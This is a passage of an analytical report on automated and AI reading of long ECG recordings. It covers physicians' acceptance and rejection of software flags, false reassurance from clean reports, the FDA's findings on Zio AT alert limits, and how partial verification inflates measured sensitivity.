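Physicians in the clinic might check more carefully because they know the patient and are responsible for the result. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, re-read 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%), from 382 patients.

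For 92 of the 382 patients (24%), the physician who ordered the ECG did not correct the label. As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots, and 90 had unnecessary tests. Forty-three were diagnosed with AF that comes and goes. This diagnosis is hard to disprove later because physicians expect a normal ECG between episodes.

A later editorial, *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* (Bittencourt, 2025), gives worse figures for what is evidently the same study. Bittencourt writes that physicians left more than two-thirds of the wrong AF labels uncorrected and that a third of the wrong diagnoses led to inappropriate drugs. The original figures are 24% and 10% of patients.

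Lindow and colleagues repeated the study in Swedish primary care, and Bae, Lee and colleagues repeated it in a hospital (*Erroneous Computer Electrocardiogram Interpretation of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences*, 2012). The Swedish figures include atrial flutter.

| Study | Setting | AF labels that were wrong | Wrong labels left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 19% | 24% (of patients) |
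| Bae and colleagues | Hospital | 9% | 15% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 9% | 47% |

Lindow and colleagues could find the Swedish physicians' interpretations for 77 of the wrong labels, and the physicians had accepted 36 of them. Twelve patients started anticoagulants, which prevent clots but raise the risk of bleeding. The records showed no major bleeding. In all nine cases where a physician asked a cardiologist, the cardiologist corrected the label.

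A Swedish physician who accepted every AF or flutter label without looking at the ECG would have been right 91% of the time. A busy physician therefore has little reason to check each label, and the 9% of patients with a wrong one bear the consequences.

Premature beats caused 53% of the false labels in Sweden, because they make the rhythm irregular. Over two weeks, they could produce the same false label many times in one patient, and a reader might mistake the repetition for confirmation. But long recordings also help readers, who can check the minutes before and after a doubtful stretch if the service gives them access.

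### Changing a report and correcting it

Hospitals can easily count how often physicians change automated reports, but a high rate may not prove that physicians are checking them. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared 159,630 automated reports on short ECGs at a Los Angeles hospital with the versions physicians signed. Physicians changed 49,889 of the automated reports (31.3%).

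Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in the text as a change, so rewording a report counted the same as removing a false diagnosis of a heart attack. They did not have independent experts re-read the ECGs, so a change may have introduced an error, and an unchanged report may contain a mistake that the physician accepted.

Two physicians can have the same change rate even if one corrects every serious error and the other misses them all. For example, if each signs 1,000 reports, 100 of which contain a serious error, the first could change only those 100 while the second rewords 100 correct reports, giving both a change rate of 10%.

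Trends in the rate at which physicians changed reports are just as ambiguous. The rate was 42% in 2011 and 2012, rose to 48% in 2015 and 2016, and fell to 18% by 2023. Chiu and colleagues plausibly suggest that newer versions of the software needed fewer corrections, but the rate would also fall if physicians checked less carefully. The rate also varied with experience, but nobody can say which group did best without knowing which reports were wrong. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 25% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28%.

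The 31.3% also depends on which reports were included. The team excluded physicians who had changed nearly every report and sampled 10,000 ECGs from each of the eight busiest readers, who still account for half the total.

Physicians removed "anterior infarct", a sign of an old or current heart attack, from 45% of the reports that contained it. For abnormal rhythms, they added a term 6,589 times and deleted one 4,971 times. Some of the additions will have replaced a wrong rhythm, but others probably named a rhythm the software had not mentioned. Physicians can add an unmentioned rhythm on a one-page ECG because they see the whole signal, which they don't in flagged-only review.

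### Advice with errors planted in it

Modern AI is more accurate than the programs in most of these ECG studies, and readers may trust it more. Several recent experiments tested how incorrect AI advice affects other medical decisions.

In one study, Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI product was suggesting how to grade mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct grades from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong far more often than a product on sale should be.

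Wrong AI advice can still mislead physicians who have been trained to judge it critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included judging its output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% in the group with unaltered advice.

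After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, averaged over all six cases. If only the three cases with flawed advice did harm, the loss on those was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Senior surgeons also accept flawed answers. In *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery* (Leon, Feng and colleagues, 2026), they rated five language models' answers to 15 difficult scenarios, then could revise their ratings after seeing reference answers written by experts. They changed 7.6% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way, and Leon and colleagues conclude that over-acceptance was the most frequent failure. However, the surgeons were rating answers, not treating patients, and some may have changed their ratings only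 out of deference to the reference. The models, which included GPT-4 and o1, are also much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but surgeons won't necessarily notice a larger share of them.

Other studies found much smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a larger fall of 9.6 points among students. Participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, which may have protected them from its errors. Having readers answer first would be hard to arrange with a long ECG.

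*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial with real AI errors. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, or one in ten, a pathologist adopted the wrong prediction and the case met the trial's strict definition of harm. This is a far lower rate than in the mammography experiment. Pathologists may find errors in lung tissue easier to recognise, or planted errors may be more persuasive than real ones. The rate at which cardiologists accept wrong flags could lie anywhere between the two results, and will probably differ between an obvious burst of noise and a convincing imitation of ventricular tachycardia.

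### Rejecting a true flag

Readers who distrust software can make the opposite mistake and dismiss correct labels. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in the same 46 physicians. The physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answers with sources and could change their own. The model's errors were real mistakes, not ones planted for the study. The physicians' average accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

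Physicians did not adopt the model's answer in 61 of the 171 cases (36%) where they were wrong and the model was right. They gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the model was wrong. The two rates are almost equal, but there were more cases of physicians rejecting good advice because the model was usually right.

The physicians seemed to be swayed by whether the sources looked convincing. When they judged that at least one source supported the model's answer, they adopted 77% of right answers but resisted only 35% of wrong ones. When they saw no support in the sources, they adopted 34% of right answers and resisted 92% of wrong ones. The second comparison rests on 48 cases, and physicians who already found an answer plausible may have judged its sources more favorably. An ECG flag also comes with evidence, the ECG strip, and noise that looks like an arrhythmia could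 mislead a reader in the same way.

False flags can lead even readers who reason well to reject true episodes. Suppose the appearance of a strip favours ventricular tachycardia over noise by three to one. If 68% of such flags have been true in the past, as with the technicians' reports in DRAI MARTINI, this one has about an 86% chance of being real. If only 27% have been true, as with the model's flags, the chance is about 53%. A reader who knows the software's record should therefore demand clearer evidence before accepting a flag, and will then reject some true episodes with unusual shapes. For a dangerous rhythm, a chance of 53% or even 20% should still lead to a closer look, but a reader who has dismissed dozens of false alarms that day may stop distinguishing between flags that are doubtful and flags that can be safely ignored.

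Similarly, in experiments, volunteers searching pictures for tools missed a larger share of the tools when they were rare. Reviewing a list of mostly false flags is similar, although a reader judging a marked strip doesn't have to search for the target first.

*Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation* shows how many flags people may have to dismiss. In this feasibility study for the SAFER screening programme, 2,141 people recorded 162,515 ECGs, and an algorithm flagged abnormalities in the ECGs of 1,538 people. A nurse judged that 1,348 of these people had no sign of possible AF and sent the ECGs of the other 190 to cardiologists. The nurse was probably right in most cases, since the algorithm flagged abnormalities of any kind. But if the nurse dismissed a true case of AF, the cardiologists could not have caught it, because they never saw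 those ECGs.

Clinicians commonly distrust ECG software. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 British clinicians, most of whom did not trust automated readings of short ECGs. One recalled that the first lesson in reading an ECG was "to ignore the automated rule". Another was terrified when a machine reported a major heart attack that the clinician could not see on the trace. Yet the clinicians interviewed expected to trust future AI if it proved accurate. The published version of the study, *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, reaches the same conclusion.

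Clinicians' reported trust in AI is a weak guide to whether they follow its recommendations. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a small experiment in which the participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The article also cites a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied on AI very little overall, so the balance between accepting wrong advice and dismissing right advice varies with the task and the reader.

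In the Brno study, fellows failed to accept about one in nine correct suggestions. In DRAI MARTINI, the model correctly reported about 226 critical findings per 1,000 patients. As a rough estimate, physicians who rejected those findings at the same rate would miss about 25 diagnoses per 1,000 patients, roughly eight times the 3.2 that the model itself missed. Experienced cardiologists should do better than the junior fellows, who saw a wrong suggestion half the time. Repeated episodes would also help, since a physician would have to reject all twenty flagged runs of AF to miss the diagnosis in a patient who had twenty, though one rejection would be enough if the patient had only a single 12-second run of ventricular tachycardia.

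## When does a report of "nothing found" reassure wrongly?

A clean report after two weeks of monitoring means that nobody confirmed a dangerous arrhythmia in the recorded signal. A patient may take it to mean that they don't have one. But the software or the physician may have missed it, the signal may have been too noisy to read, or the arrhythmia may not have occurred during those two weeks.

### How many true arrhythmias reach the report

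Readers do not confirm every correct flag. Allowing for that, the share of true arrhythmias that reach the report, or the sensitivity of the whole chain, is

P(flag) × P(reader confirms, given a flag) + P(no flag) × P(reader finds it anyway).

In DRAI MARTINI, the DeepRhythmAI model flagged 98.6% of critical arrhythmias, counted by diagnosis. No published study seems to have measured how often physicians confirm true flags from long recordings, so the 95% used here is an assumption. In direct-to-physician reporting, physicians see only the flagged signal, and the last term is zero. The chain then detects

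0.986 × 0.95 + 0.014 × 0 = 0.937, or 93.7%.

Of 1,000 true findings, the model never flags 14, physicians dismiss 49, and 937 reach the report.

On these numbers, physicians fail to confirm more than three times as many findings as the model misses. A perfect model would raise the share of findings that are both flagged and confirmed by only 1.3 percentage points, to 95%, while having physicians confirm 98% of true flags instead of 95% would raise it by 3 points.

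Physicians can also dismiss what technicians report. The technicians in DRAI MARTINI found 80.3% of critical arrhythmias, and if physicians confirmed 95% of those, 76.3% would reach the report. The model would lose its advantage only if physicians dismissed about 23% of its true flags while dismissing only 5% of the technicians' findings. For long runs of ventricular tachycardia, they would have to dismiss about 38% of its true flags. They might dismiss that many because most of the model's ventricular tachycardia flags are false, which can lead readers to reject true ones too.

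Both totals are probably somewhat too high, because Johnson and colleagues could not count arrhythmias that the model and the technicians both missed.

### The same software in different patients

A clean report is less reliable in groups of patients where arrhythmias are more common. The table shows by how much, calculated from the model's sensitivity of 98.6% and average specificity of 98.1% in DRAI MARTINI. For example, if 20% of 1,000 patients have a critical arrhythmia in their recording, about 788 get a clean result, and about three of those are wrong.

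The last two columns of the table add the assumed 5% of true flags that physicians dismiss.

| Patients with an arrhythmia | Negative predictive value, software alone | Wrong clean results | Negative predictive value, software and physician | Wrong clean results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,300 | 99.7% | 1 in 300 |
| 20% | 99.6% | 1 in 280 | 98.4% | 1 in 63 |
| 50% | 98.6% | 1 in 70 | 93.9% | 1 in 16 |

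Physicians would also reject false flags and so add some correct clean reports, but this hardly changes the figures.

The model's published negative predictive value of 99.9% corresponds to the top row. The rates in DRAI MARTINI imply that each critical rhythm occurred, on average, in about 4.6% of patients. Johnson and colleagues warn that the predictive value may differ in other populations. The sensitivity and specificity are averages for single rhythms, so applying them to whole patients is an approximation.

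### A clean report after fainting

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman fainted a month ago, wore a patch for 14 days without fainting again, and received a clean report. Johnson and colleagues do not report results by reason for monitoring, so nobody knows whether the model finds 98.6% of critical arrhythmias in patients who have fainted.

The 20% row is a plausible starting point, because 20% is the middle of Steinberg and colleagues' range for how often one to four weeks of recording leads to a diagnosis after fainting. Some of those diagnoses may show that the rhythm was normal during a faint, so the share with an arrhythmia could be lower. If 20% is about right, between one in 280 and one in 63 clean reports would miss an arrhythmia in the recording.

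A larger risk is that she has an arrhythmia that didn't occur in those 14 days. By the same committee's estimates, again taking the middle of each range, 20 of 100 patients who have fainted would get a diagnosis from a few weeks of recording, and 40 would get one from up to three years with a device under the skin. Of the 80 patients without a diagnosis after the short recording, 20 (one in four) would get one later.

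That comparison is rough because physicians tend to choose implanted monitors for patients whose fainting is harder to explain, and some of the arrhythmias may have developed only after the first recording. Even so, one in four is so much larger than one in 63 that better software or more careful reading could remove only a small part of the uncertainty for this patient.

Her clean report would be more reassuring if she had fainted while wearing the patch, because a readable signal showing a normal rhythm during the faint would be strong evidence that an arrhythmia did not cause it. She did not faint during the two weeks of recording, so the report cannot provide that evidence, however well the software analysed the signal.

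### Arrhythmias outside the recording

The M-KEEPS study shows how often a second device can find an arrhythmia after a clean report. *Symptom-Triggered 6-Lead ECG Monitoring Significantly Increases Arrhythmia Detection Beyond Traditional Ambulatory Monitoring* (Dzikowicz, Aktas and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which included 350 patients with palpitations and dizziness at a hospital in Rochester, New York. Each patient wore the monitor their physician had ordered, which for 245 of them recorded for only one or two days. They also carried a KardiaMobile 6L, a handheld recorder that works with a smartphone. For 30 days, they were to make a one-minute recording whenever they had symptoms, and some scheduled recordings at the start.

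The worn monitors detected a significant arrhythmia in 27 patients and the handheld device in 52. In 39 patients, only the handheld device detected one, and in 23 of these it was AF. The worn monitors produced 313 reports without a significant arrhythmia, so about one in eight patients with such a report had a significant arrhythmia that the handheld device recorded.

Clean reports from longer recordings could also reassure wrongly. Among 84 patients with a clean report from a patch meant to be worn for at least seven days, the handheld device found an arrhythmia in 14, or one in six. Dzikowicz and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance and call it exploratory.

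The handheld device also missed arrhythmias that the worn monitor found in 14 patients. A person has to notice symptoms and be able to hold the device, and the patients made few recordings between midnight and six in the morning. The results therefore support combining the two methods rather than replacing one with the other.

The study provides less evidence about people with no previous heart-rhythm problem. More than a fifth of the patients had a known arrhythmia, most often AF, and finding AF again in such a patient may change little. Among the 272 patients with no known arrhythmia, the handheld device found one in about 17 and the worn monitors in 10, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes the gain in this group as particularly notable.

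Dzikowicz and colleagues also do not report how many of the 39 arrhythmias happened after the worn monitor had come off. The monitor's software or readers may have missed some while it was still recording. AliveCor, which makes the handheld device, funded the study with an unrestricted grant, and Jonathan Steinberg, the paper's last author, holds stock options in the company.

None of this applies directly to the woman who fainted. Someone who loses consciousness without warning can't start a recording, and the study excluded anyone with unexplained fainting in the past year because such patients probably need continuous or implanted monitoring.

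### What a clean report may leave out

Even if the arrhythmia occurs while the patient is wearing the device, the signal may be unreadable. AI-HEART, the platform that Kontou and colleagues describe, either excludes stretches of poor signal from the arrhythmia analysis or marks them for the clinician. If the report doesn't show what was excluded, the clinician can't tell a night without arrhythmia from a night of unreadable signal. In a 14-day recording, 5% unreadable signal is nearly 17 hours. Those hours may not be randomly distributed, since a patient who collapses during an arrhythmia can pull an electrode loose.

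"Nothing found" can reassure wrongly when there is no usable recording. In M-KEEPS, ten patients had trouble with their worn monitor and never got a report. The main analysis counted them as having no arrhythmia detected. That is a fair way to compare how much two devices detect, but in a clinic, a missing report should lead to a different decision than a report of no arrhythmia.

A model can also miss a rhythm because it has no label for it. AI-HEART's classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of classes, so a rhythm that isn't on the list is labelled as something else or put in a class for unspecified signal and noise. The list that Kontou and colleagues print includes AF, supraventricular tachycardia and several kinds of atrioventricular block. It omits ventricular tachycardia and pauses, although their description of the training data mentions ventricular tachycardia. The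 platform may still detect these in another way, for example by counting consecutive ventricular beats. A buyer would need to ask whether it does, because the absence of ventricular tachycardia from a report means little if the software cannot identify it.

Duration thresholds can also keep an episode out of the report. M-KEEPS counted pauses of three seconds or more as significant arrhythmias, so a 3.2-second pause qualified, but the same pause was too short to count as critical in DRAI MARTINI. The DRAI MARTINI model detected pauses of 2 to 3.5 seconds with a sensitivity of 98%, compared with 49% for the technicians. Whether a physician learns of such a pause therefore depends on the reporting rules as well as the model. The pause could be an important finding if the patient was dizzy when it occurred.

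A reader would notice that only by comparing the time of the symptom with the signal. If the patient forgets to press the button, or the reader checks the list of flags but not the moments the patient marked, the report may be clean even though the recording contains the explanation for the symptom. The reverse mistake is to assume that a dangerous rhythm would have caused symptoms. According to a marketing sheet from iRhythm (2026), which sells the Zio patches, fewer than 20% of patients with arrhythmias had symptoms that coincided with the rhythm. The company benefits from the case for continuous recording, but if the figure is roughly right, feeling well for two weeks is weak evidence of a normal rhythm.

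### The alerts that Zio AT did not send

In all these routes, the flags reach someone, but some flags from iRhythm's Zio AT patch did not. Zio AT sends detected events to a monitoring centre while the patient is still wearing it, unlike the patch that patients post back at the end. The centre can then alert the physician, who later receives a final report on the whole recording.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected iRhythm in the summer of 2022. According to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023), sent to the company on 25 May 2023, each device could transmit only 100 events triggered by the patient and 500 detected automatically. After that, it stopped sending data for review. Over 14 days, 500 events is about 36 a day, so patients with very frequent episodes or false detections would reach the limit first.

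The instructions for physicians did not mention the limit. A small notice appeared on the report when a device was close to the limit or had reached it, but nothing explained what the notice meant or what to do next. Patients received no warning. The FDA had cleared the device for long-term monitoring of patients who were not in critical care, but iRhythm promoted it for "near real-time monitoring" of high-risk patients. A physician who relied on that description could reasonably have taken several days without an alert as good news.

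iRhythm had known of complaints about the limit since at least 2019. The FDA found that these complaints included two deaths as well as significant arrhythmias that physicians had not heard about. The inspectors' own list of observations, FDA (2022), which is not a final finding by the agency, gives more detail. It counts 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes severe enough to require an alert. In one, a patient had 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia and lost consciousness, and the company reported the episode a week later. In another, a patient died after ventricular tachycardia and ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and pump no blood. The physician had asked for immediate notification of such events and received it eight days later.

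The inspectors called the device a contributing factor in that death. A prompt alert might not have saved the patient, because ventricular fibrillation can kill within minutes. Earlier alerts might have helped other patients whose arrhythmias gave more warning. iRhythm argued that the limit was part of the design and not a defect, but the FDA rejected this because devices were reaching the limit more often than the company had expected.

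The system also collected ECGs that nobody could read because the patient's registration was incomplete. The inspectors found that the company sometimes had the patient's details but was holding back reports until it received billing or insurance information. The FDA confirmed 39 examples of inaccessible data, some containing arrhythmias that required a call to the physician.

In at least three complaints, the patch recorded the arrhythmia, but the physician learned of it from the final report, too late for an urgent response. These were transmission failures that more careful reading could not have prevented. For services that promise alerts during monitoring, the chain formula therefore needs one more factor, the chance that a flag reaches a reader in time.

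iRhythm began a recall in September 2022, though it did not withdraw the patches. The FDA record describes an update to the manual and information pamphlet, which now had to cover the transmission limits and the registration delays. The agency cleared the company's earlier design changes in October 2024, according to Medical Device Network's *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning* (2024). About a week later came a second clearance for design changes and labelling, as MedTech Dive reported. Zio AT stayed on the market throughout.

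The warning letter was still open when iRhythm presented its results at the end of April 2026, according to MarketBeat (2026). The company had planned to submit a successor, Zio MCT, to the FDA in 2025. According to Benzinga's *iRhythm Technologies Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), it now expects to submit it in 2027 and has meanwhile bought VitalConnect, which already has a cleared device of this kind.

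### Harm from missed arrhythmias and from brief ones

The Zio AT complaints are the most concrete accounts of harm, but they can't show how often it happens, because a complaint depends on someone noticing a missing alert and reporting it to the company. After the inspection, iRhythm reviewed 999,328 complaints and sent the FDA 13 reports of possible harm or malfunction. The FDA replied that the company had left out at least two cases.

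The large studies of AI analysis do not fill this gap. DRAI MARTINI counted missed diagnoses but not any strokes, collapses or deaths that followed. A count that weights all misses equally is a poor measure of harm, because the harm must vary greatly by rhythm. A patient with undetected complete heart block may go without a pacemaker, and one with undetected AF may go without a drug that prevents strokes, while many short runs of supraventricular tachycardia probably do no damage.

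A drawback of more sensitive detection is over-diagnosis, which means correctly finding an arrhythmia that would never have harmed the patient. The patient may then have tests, worry, and take drugs with side effects. Checking the ECG again doesn't prevent this, because a second reader would agree with the finding, unlike with a false alarm.

Brief AF is the main example. A single 40-second episode in a 14-day recording is about 0.003% of the recording, yet it passes the usual 30-second threshold and gives the patient the same diagnosis as someone whose AF never stops. Both may receive anticoagulants, which carry a risk of bleeding, but the patient with one short episode may benefit much less. Johnson and colleagues point to evidence that people with short, silent episodes may also benefit from anticoagulants, including a trial led by Jeff Healey, one of the leaders of DRAI MARTINI. If so,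 some of these episodes are worth finding, but it is hard to know which ones.

In the AMALFI screening trial, posting patches to about 2,500 people led to only 36 additional diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, 172 against 136 in the control group, according to the American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025). The participants were 78 years old on average, and 19% had already had a stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The main outcome was a diagnosis in the medical record, which cannot show how many of the 36 benefited from being diagnosed.

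Raising the duration threshold would spare some patients an unnecessary diagnosis but wrongly reassure others. Reporting every finding would instead flag many that may not matter. In AMALFI's pilot, about 97% of the complete reports contained AF or an incidental finding, so a physician had to decide whether the finding mattered for nearly every patient.

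## How do studies know what was really in the recording?

To measure how many arrhythmias software misses, researchers need to know how many the recording contains. The surest way to find out is to have experts read every beat without seeing the software's results. Egorov and colleagues had three cardiologists judge 291 day-long recordings, but no large study of longer recordings appears to have attempted a full expert reading.

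The expert panels in DRAI MARTINI needed about 31 hours of expert time for each hour of ECG. At that rate, one 14-day recording would take more than 10,000 hours, and the study had 14,606 recordings. Experts would read long stretches of normal rhythm faster than difficult strips, but even at ten times the speed, one recording would take over 1,000 hours.

PhysioNet, an online archive of physiological recordings, describes five databases that manufacturers use to test ECG software. Typically, two or more cardiologists independently marked each beat. Three of the databases each took large teams more than five years to build. Together, the five contain about 261 hours of signal, less than one two-week patch records.

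### Arrhythmias that both methods miss

Most researchers check only part of the signal. In the Paris Holter study, Fiorina and colleagues had an expert review only the disagreements, and in DRAI MARTINI, Johnson and colleagues showed their panels only selected strips. Both studies used partial verification, checking only some cases, usually the flagged or disputed ones, against the reference standard.

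Partial verification makes sensitivity look too high if both methods miss the same arrhythmia. In the invented example below, 100 patients have an arrhythmia. The AI finds it in 90 of them and the technicians in 80, so their true sensitivities are 90% and 80%. The apparent sensitivities depend on how many patients both methods miss.

| Patients missed by both | Known arrhythmias | Apparent sensitivity, AI | Apparent sensitivity, technicians |
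|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 98 | 92% | 82% |
| 10 | 90 | 100% | 89% |

In the last row, the technicians miss every arrhythmia that the AI misses, so the AI appears perfect even though it misses the arrhythmia in one patient in ten. Those ten patients count as having no arrhythmia, which hardly affects specificity because so many other patients have none. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* explains this effect for screening trials. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that partial verification makes specificity look too low, but that happens when researchers leave unchecked patients out of the calculation instead of counting them as healthy.

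Johnson and colleagues correctly argue that shared misses would lower the sensitivity of both methods but leave the AI ahead. The absolute difference also stays the same, with the technicians missing ten more patients than the AI in every row of the table. But the ratio of misses changes. The technicians really miss twice as many patients as the AI, yet in the last row they appear to miss ten and the AI none. The published ratio of 14 in DRAI MARTINI is therefore probably too high. If both methods had missed another five diagnoses per 1,000 patients, the true ratio would be about six.

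A similar method for evaluating laboratory tests is called discrepancy analysis. Researchers compare a new test with an imperfect one and use a third test to settle the disagreements. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, notes that experts typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased. When no accepted reference exists, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* lists "positive and negative agreement" as the preferred terms, rather than sensitivity and specificity.

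Fiorina and colleagues acknowledge that combining both platforms' findings overestimates sensitivity, but argue that it is the only fair way to compare the platforms. That defence is reasonable for comparing platforms, but it doesn't help a clinic that wants to know how many arrhythmias it would miss by reading only the flags.

### Estimating the shared misses

Capture–recapture, which ecologists use for the similar problem of counting the fish in a lake, can give a rough estimate for DRAI MARTINI. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked. If the two catches are independent, they can use that share to estimate how many fish they have never caught.

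The published rates imply about 229 true critical findings per 1,000 patients:

| Per 1,000 patients | Technicians found it | Technicians missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI found it | about 181 | 44.3 |
| AI missed it | 3.2 | unknown |

The technicians found about 184 of these arrhythmias, and the model missed 3.2 of those, or 1.7%. If the model also missed 1.7% of the arrhythmias that the technicians overlooked, the number that escaped both is

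44.3 × 3.2 / 181 ≈ 0.8 per 1,000 patients.

That is about 11 diagnoses in the whole sample, and it would lower the model's sensitivity only from 98.6% to 98.3%. This is a rough calculation from published rates, not a result that Johnson and colleagues report. The uncertainty in the model's sensitivity alone would allow values from about 0.3 to 1.3.

A larger problem is the assumption that the two methods miss arrhythmias independently. Both used the same two leads, so a loose electrode or a burst of muscle noise could hide an arrhythmia from both. Some rhythms are also hard for anyone to classify. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, a review, describes an earlier neural network that read single-lead recordings and made mistakes very similar to those of expert cardiologists.

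Suppose that, per 1,000 patients, ten critical arrhythmias occur in noisy signal, where the model finds 40% of them and the technicians find 30%. Even if their misses in the noisy signal are independent, both would miss 4.2 of the ten (60% × 70%), and about 0.3 more in the clean signal, for a total of 4.5. The other three numbers in the table could still be exactly as published if nearly all the remaining arrhythmias were easy for the model to find. The same data are therefore compatible with more than five times as many shared misses as the simple estimate. The model's sensitivity would then be about 97%, and technicians would miss six times as many diagnoses as the model, rather than 14 times as many.

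Technicians and the model seem more likely to miss the same difficult arrhythmias, which would put the number that escape both above 0.8 per 1,000. The number might be lower if technicians mostly miss arrhythmias when they are tired and the model mostly misses unusual waveforms. In either case, the calculation cannot account for arrhythmias that neither could ever recognise.

### Reading a random sample in full

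A more direct approach is to audit recordings in which the software flagged nothing. Researchers choose some of these at random, and experts read them from beginning to end. This can uncover arrhythmias that every other method missed, but it takes many recordings to show that misses are rare.

If experts read a random sample of *n* of these recordings and find no arrhythmia that the software missed, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true miss rate is about 3/*n*. This is because, if the software misses an arrhythmia in a share *p* of the recordings, the chance that the sample contains no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. With 300 recordings and no misses, the limit is about 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, experts would need to read about 3,000 recordings and find no misses.

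If scrolling quickly through a 14-day recording takes 20 minutes, 3,000 recordings would take 1,000 hours. Spending a tenth of a second on each beat would take about 117,000 hours. Quick scrolling is feasible, but the reader might overlook a 12-second arrhythmia, especially after hundreds of recordings without one.

Researchers can measure how often readers detect arrhythmias by mixing in recordings known to contain them, without telling the readers which they are. If the readers find only 80% of those arrhythmias, an audit of 3,000 recordings with no detected misses supports an upper limit of 1 in 800 on the miss rate, not 1 in 1,000.

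Software can also fail an audit when its true miss rate is below the limit. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, a sample of 3,000 recordings has a 78% chance of containing at least one miss, and a single miss raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per 1,000. Researchers who expect a rate near their limit therefore need a larger sample. DeepRhythmAI might fail by a wide margin. On the worst-case estimate from DRAI MARTINI, one clean report in 210 omits an arrhythmia that technicians found, so a sample of 3,000 recordings would contain about 14 misses.

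Fiorina and colleagues had one electrophysiologist fully check a random 5% of the recordings on which the two platforms agreed, which is at most 50 recordings. They don't report what this check found. Even if it found nothing, the upper limit on the share of recordings with arrhythmias that both platforms missed would be about 6%, or 60 in 1,000. Adding 60 such recordings to the 222 already known to contain arrhythmias would lower a platform's detection rate from an apparent 95% to about 75%. The true number of shared misses is probably much smaller, but 50 recordings are too few to show that.

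The electrophysiologist could also see both platforms' analyses. A reader who knows that two earlier readings found nothing may search less carefully, as readers seem to have done in the mammography experiment when the software marked nothing. A blinded reader would have been a stronger check, though with a sample this small, the limit would still have been about 6%.

### Beats, episodes or patients

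Counting beats can mislead even more than counting episodes. Suppose a patient has 3,000 premature ventricular beats in two weeks, 30 of which form a single 12-second run of ventricular tachycardia. If the software labels all the scattered beats but misses the run, the patient doesn't get the diagnosis. The software's sensitivity is still 99% by beat, although it is zero by episode of ventricular tachycardia.

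Counting episodes requires a rule for where one ends and the next begins. Bis, Gościńska-Bis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Remote Monitoring After Cardiac Surgery*, confirmed 18 episodes of atrial fibrillation (AF) in 11 patients, each of whom used one of two devices. On the continuous recorder, each unbroken period of AF was one episode. On the handheld device, patients made 30-second recordings three times a day and whenever they had symptoms, and consecutive recordings with AF counted as one episode until a recording showed normal rhythm. A patient whose AF stopped and restarted several times overnight would be counted as having several episodes on the continuous recorder but perhaps only one on the handheld device.

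The two groups' recordings were also checked differently. Staff at a monitoring centre read every handheld recording, including those that the algorithm called normal. For the continuous recorder, the study team relied on the device's alerts and daily report. The staff could therefore catch AF that the handheld device's algorithm missed, but the study team would probably not have seen AF that the continuous recorder's algorithm missed. Bis and colleagues did not set out to measure the algorithms' accuracy, but a study that did would need to check both devices the same way.

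A large number of episodes can also make results look more precise than they are. Two hundred episodes from one patient come from the same heart and often the same electrode position, so they provide much less evidence than one episode from each of 200 patients. DRAI MARTINI avoids this problem by limiting the number of strips per patient.

The patient is usually the best unit for judging whether flagged-only review is safe, because a missed diagnosis affects a patient. But patients with a single episode need a separate count, because a high average could hide poor results among them.

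### When the experts disagree

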